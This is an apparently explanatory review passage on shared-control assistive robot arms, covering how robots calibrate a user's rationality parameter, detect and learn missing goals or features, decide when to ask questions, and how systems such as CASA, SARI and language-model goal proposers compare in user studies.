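One possible remedy is to measure how noisily a person steers during a task the robot can recognize. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues suggested that designers use a few simulated motions to set the threshold for misspecification, but these don't reflect a particular user's tremor.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, with Brown and Dragan again among the co-authors, tested a more personal way to calibrate β. They returned to the older reading of β as a property of the person's behaviour. They told people what objective to pursue, observed how well they pursued it and chose the β that made this behaviour most probable. They then used that β to infer objectives the computer had not been told.

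In simulations, a fitted β gave much better results than the usual β = 1 when people were noisier than that value implies. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If someone makes a choice 3 units worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under her true objective is at most e^(−3β), which is 5 per cent at β = 1 but about one in three million at β = 5. A computer that assumes too high a β will therefore all but rule out her true objective after one such mistake. Fitting β also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with those who were too optimistic about what would happen.

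In the user study, seven people moved a dot across a grid of coloured tiles, with each colour worth a set number of points. For each of five scoring rules, they gave five demonstrations and chose the better of two ready-made routes five times. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the dot move six times a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. They fitted β on four of the rules and tested it on the fifth. Compared with β = 1, the fitted value led to better inferences from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for choices between routes (p = 0.34), which people found easy. The gain was clearest when the computer could decide which kind of input to ask for (p = 0.0001). The p-values may overstate the evidence, because they treat the 35 trials as independent when trials by the same person are not.

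The result is directly relevant to CASA's learning step, which fixes β at 1. If a user's demonstrations are noisier than this value assumes, the robot may treat her mistakes as part of the task. Fitting β to her first could reduce this risk, though Ghosal and colleagues worked with a small grid, not with neural networks and a robot arm.

The study by Ghosal and colleagues doesn't show whether calibration can distinguish clumsiness from novelty, because the computer's hypotheses covered the whole range of scoring rules and so included every objective it encountered. The study also didn't test shared control with a robot, and its authors caution against treating all human behaviour as noisy rationality.

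A robot could in principle compare β̂ with the user's usual value instead of with 1. Someone who normally scores 0.5 on known tasks would then get help at 0.5, and a drop to 0.05 would suggest a new task. The usual value would need regular updating, since pain and fatigue can change how a person steers within a day. The comparison would also work less well for people with more severe impairments, because if their β̂ is already close to zero on tasks the robot knows, a new task can hardly lower it further.

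## From handing back control to asking for what is missing, 2021 to 2026

When no known intent explains the user's steering, CASA asks for demonstrations of the whole task. A low β̂ indicates that something is missing but not what, so the robot has to infer that from complete motions. If a user demonstrates carrying a cup past a laptop, her motions may differ from the robot's in height, speed, tilt and distance to the laptop all at once, and a neural network can learn the wrong difference. In later work, Bobu tries to narrow the request to the missing part.

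### Teaching one feature at a time

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues proposed that the person teach the missing feature directly. The person guides the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from right above the laptop to far from it. The robot then trains a neural network to give every earlier position on the path a higher value than every later one. A path of 20 positions contains 190 such pairs, so a few paths provide a lot of training data. The network becomes a new feature, and the robot then learns how much weight to give it.

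In tests on a seven-jointed arm and in a simulated user study, teaching the robot the missing feature took less data than learning a whole objective with deep inverse reinforcement learning, and generalised better. But the person must know which feature is missing and be able to show it by moving the arm.

A robot may also have the right feature but have learned it badly, perhaps because the laptop always stood in the same place during training. If the robot treats this as a missing feature, it will add a near-duplicate each time, and a long list of overlapping features makes wrong inferences more likely. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues addressed this in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their robot first determines whether a feature is missing or badly learned. It learns a new feature only if one is missing, and otherwise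 expands the training data for the existing one.

### Indifferent or inattentive?

The 2020 and 2021 papers use a single β for everything the person does. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) gave each feature its own β. In their example, someone demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot concludes that the distance doesn't matter and later carries the cup uncomfortably close to the laptop.

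Their model scores motions with a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …)

Here φ₁(ξ) is the amount of the first feature in the motion ξ, θ₁ is how much the person cares about it, and β₁ is how consistently her demonstrations reflect it. The formula contains β₁ and θ₁ only as a product. The product is zero if she cares about the laptop but pays it no attention, and also if she pays attention but doesn't care. The formula predicts exactly the same motions in both cases, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which is true. Scaling the weights, as in 2020, doesn't help when each feature has its own β.

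The robot can learn more by directing the person's attention to a particular feature. It names the feature, for instance by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. If the person cared about the laptop all along, her new demonstrations should consistently stay away from it.

The robot chooses which feature to name by looking at how much each one varied across the first demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. Some features naturally vary more than others, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who pursued every possible combination of features and recorded how much each feature varied when pursued and when ignored. The robot compares the variation in the real demonstrations with these records and picks the most probable set of neglected features.

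Four features give 16 possible sets, and each additional feature doubles that number. A language model therefore first removes features that few people would care about in the task, such as the distance to a fork. This also stops the robot from asking about features that vary widely because they are irrelevant.

In simulations, demonstrators gave ten initial demonstrations and up to five more. Questions about features the robot had picked generally improved its objective faster than questions about randomly chosen features. There was less to gain for height above the table, because motions that served the other three features often did well on height too.

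### The test on a real arm

Twelve people guided a Franka robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The researchers told them all four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. The robot started with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one aim, and each participant added three more. They did this once with no guidance, once after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and once after the robot had named the neglected aim.

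After the robot had learned, the researchers scored the motions it preferred on a scale from the worst test motion to the best. The score rose by 0.021 with explanations but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants had watched the robot (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < .001). Additional demonstrations thus made the robot slightly worse unless it had named the feature, in which case they improved its score by only about 2 per cent of the scale.

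Much of this difference comes from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the old ones. When the researchers left out these separate β values, the score fell by 0.017 even with explanations. When they used the separate values in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly (p ≥ .183).

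Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies the separate values, because without it the robot can't know what the person was attending to. The participants' reports support this. After an explanation, they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the named feature, but after watching the robot they often misjudged which feature it had neglected. Still, the study gives better evidence that explanations help the robot interpret demonstrations than that they improve the demonstrations.

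Explanations did not significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred them, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One participant who liked watching the robot found it easier to make a small change to a path they had just seen.

The researchers chose the feature named in each explanation, so it was always the right one, and the study didn't test whether the robot can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. Every participant knew that all four aims mattered, so the study also didn't test whether asking a question can show if someone doesn't care about a feature or has overlooked it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters.

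The method also needs a list of candidate features in advance. If a user cares about something that no feature on the list measures, such as how much noise the arm makes, the robot can't name it. It would probably find that some listed features vary widely and ask about one of those instead.

### When a question is worth asking

CASA decides when to ask for a lesson by comparing β̂ with the threshold ε. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), including Bobu, criticise thresholds of this general kind. They study language-model agents, such as a program that books flights and must decide whether to ask about the user's preferences. Many such agents keep asking until their confidence passes a fixed level. In one of the paper's tests, the best level fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty for asking a question rose, so designers would have to retune it for each setting.

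Their alternative is to estimate what a question is worth:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

The agent asks only if this value exceeds the burden on the user. Suppose two flights are equally likely to be the right one, and the right one is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. Booking now is worth 5 points on average. Asking a question that identifies the right flight raises this to 10, so the agent should ask if the burden is less than 5 points. If the right flight were worth only 1 point, the question would be worth 0.5. The agent is 50 per cent confident in both cases, so an agent that relied on a confidence threshold would make the same decision in each.

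Dong and colleagues tested the rule on a guessing game that mixed low and high stakes. The agent earned 1 point for identifying an animal from a list of 100, and 10 for diagnosing a disease from a list of 15. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01 using Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 3.65 for the best tuned alternative. But with a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and with 0.20 it scored −0.96, when an agent that never asked would have scored 0. The rule depends on the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which were less accurate for the diagnoses than for the animals.

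Teaching CASA a new task requires the user to give several demonstrations without assistance, and the benefit depends on how often she will repeat the task. If a lesson takes five minutes and the robot's help then saves 20 seconds each time, she has to repeat the task 15 times to recover the time spent teaching. The threshold ε doesn't account for how often a task will be repeated, so CASA would request the same lesson for pouring a daily drink as for a task the user will never do again. A lesson also takes more effort for someone who finds steering difficult.

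But the rule could not replace β̂, because the agent's belief again covers only a given set of possible intents. A robot could instead use β̂ to detect a missing intent, then decide whether a lesson would be worth it.

### Learning from every use

*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 papers from three leading robotics venues between 2020 and 2024. Bobu and Dylan Losey of Virginia Tech were co-authors. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was ten. Most experiments took less than an hour. The survey recommends that robots learn to recognise what they do not know and defer to the person when uncertain. CASA attempted this in 2021, but Hagenow and colleagues still present it as a need for future systems.

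In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey had dropped CASA's separate phases for helping and for learning. Their robot records every use and retrains between uses. One neural network summarises the user's steering so far, and another predicts the next command from what the user did in similar situations before. A third, the discriminator, measures how familiar the latest command is, after training to tell recorded behaviour from distorted copies of it. The less familiar the command, the more control the robot gives the user.

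Jonnavittula and colleagues compared SARI directly with CASA. Ten people without disabilities used a joystick and a UR10 robot arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour in soup and stir. Each person first tried pouring when the robot had learned only dropping, and stirring when it had learned only the other two tasks. The researchers capped the robot's share of control at 0.6.

CASA did badly on the unknown tasks. Its share of control stayed close to the cap, and people took significantly longer than they did without help (p < .001 for both tasks). SARI's share was significantly lower. On the known tasks, people also steered less with SARI than with CASA, and SARI worked against their commands less often. Nine of the ten participants preferred SARI.

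This is the most direct evidence against CASA, since in these tests it failed to do what it was designed to do. One possible reason is that dropping the lemon and pouring the soup both involve picking something up and carrying it to the middle of the pan, so a known intent could fit much of an unknown task. Another is that the learned costs came out too small, which inflates β̂.

The result also depends on how well SARI's developers implemented CASA. They learned CASA's cost functions with Guided Cost Learning, which took more than eight hours per model, while SARI took less than ten minutes. An independent comparison would be more convincing, but the result still shows that CASA's safeguard can fail when tasks resemble each other.

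SARI also has trouble with similar tasks. In simulations, its accuracy changed little as the number of goals grew to 20, but its performance declined as the number of learned skills, such as pushing a bowl and stabbing fruit, grew to eight. Jonnavittula and colleagues attribute the decline partly to different skills passing through similar positions.

They also calculated how far off the arm can end up if the discriminator fails to detect a new goal. In a simple model, the person and the robot each command a speed proportional to the arm's distance from their own goal, and the arm stops where the two commands cancel out. With the robot's share at 0.6 and the goals 10 centimetres apart, the arm stops 6 centimetres from the person's goal. New goals close to known ones are the most dangerous, because commands towards more distant goals look unfamiliar and the robot gives back control.

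### Goals from cameras and language models

Other researchers have tried to make missing goals rarer by having the robot draw up a new list for each scene. Belsare and colleagues' robot does this with a wrist camera. It detects how many objects are in view, groups the camera's depth measurements into that many clusters and treats the centre of each as a possible goal. In the task where the robot with a fixed list had helped people towards two wrong objects, the camera system could also detect the right one. People finished faster and with less effort than with the fixed list, and rated their frustration at an average of only 2.1 out of 7.

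This robot can't conclude that the user wants none of the objects. It always selects the one with the highest score, and a low score only gives the user more control. The robot can therefore still help move the arm toward an unwanted object near its path. The researchers also had to tell the robot where users could put things down.

*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) cites CASA among earlier work on shared autonomy. Its system uses a camera to find candidate regions that the gripper could grasp. The researchers tested it on recordings of one operator carrying out 20 steps in tasks such as making tea, and the right region was among the candidates every time. The system fixes its candidates at the start of each episode and then updates only their probabilities, so it can't add a region it missed. It does not yet control the robot's assistance.

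*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Losey's group, comes closer to CASA's aim. A language model receives a description of the scene and repeatedly proposes goals, such as opening the oven, until at most 5 per cent of its proposals are goals that have come up only once. It repeats the process as the scene changes, so once the user has opened the oven, it may propose putting food inside.

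The robot compares the direction of the user's commands with the direction that each goal calls for. If they differ by more than 90 degrees for every goal, it selects none, gives the user full control and passes this information to the language model for its next proposals. The robot can therefore look for new candidates before it has had a lesson. But the test is lenient, because with objects on both sides of the arm, at least one goal will usually lie within 90 degrees of the user's direction. The user's main protection is that the robot helps only when its belief in a goal exceeds 0.8, and then takes just a tenth of the control.

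Twelve people tried this system on a real robot arm. On tasks it had no prepared skills for, they did most of the steering the first time. The language model then wrote code for the new skills from their example, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded. With a rival system, where users said their goal aloud, the success rate was about two thirds. Overall, people took about as long as they did without help but spent less of that time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new system.

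A system by Du and colleagues, also from 2026, still chooses from a fixed list of five instructions, such as stacking a red block on a blue one. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, scores each instruction, and the system converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Calibration cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from about 40 percentage points to 8. This makes the probabilities more trustworthy only when the user wants one of the five listed tasks.

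The system gives the user only slightly more control when her commands disagree with the robot's. If the robot is fully confident in both the instruction and its own ability, the system's formula gives it 95 per cent of the control when their commands agree and 88 per cent when the user steers in exactly the opposite direction.
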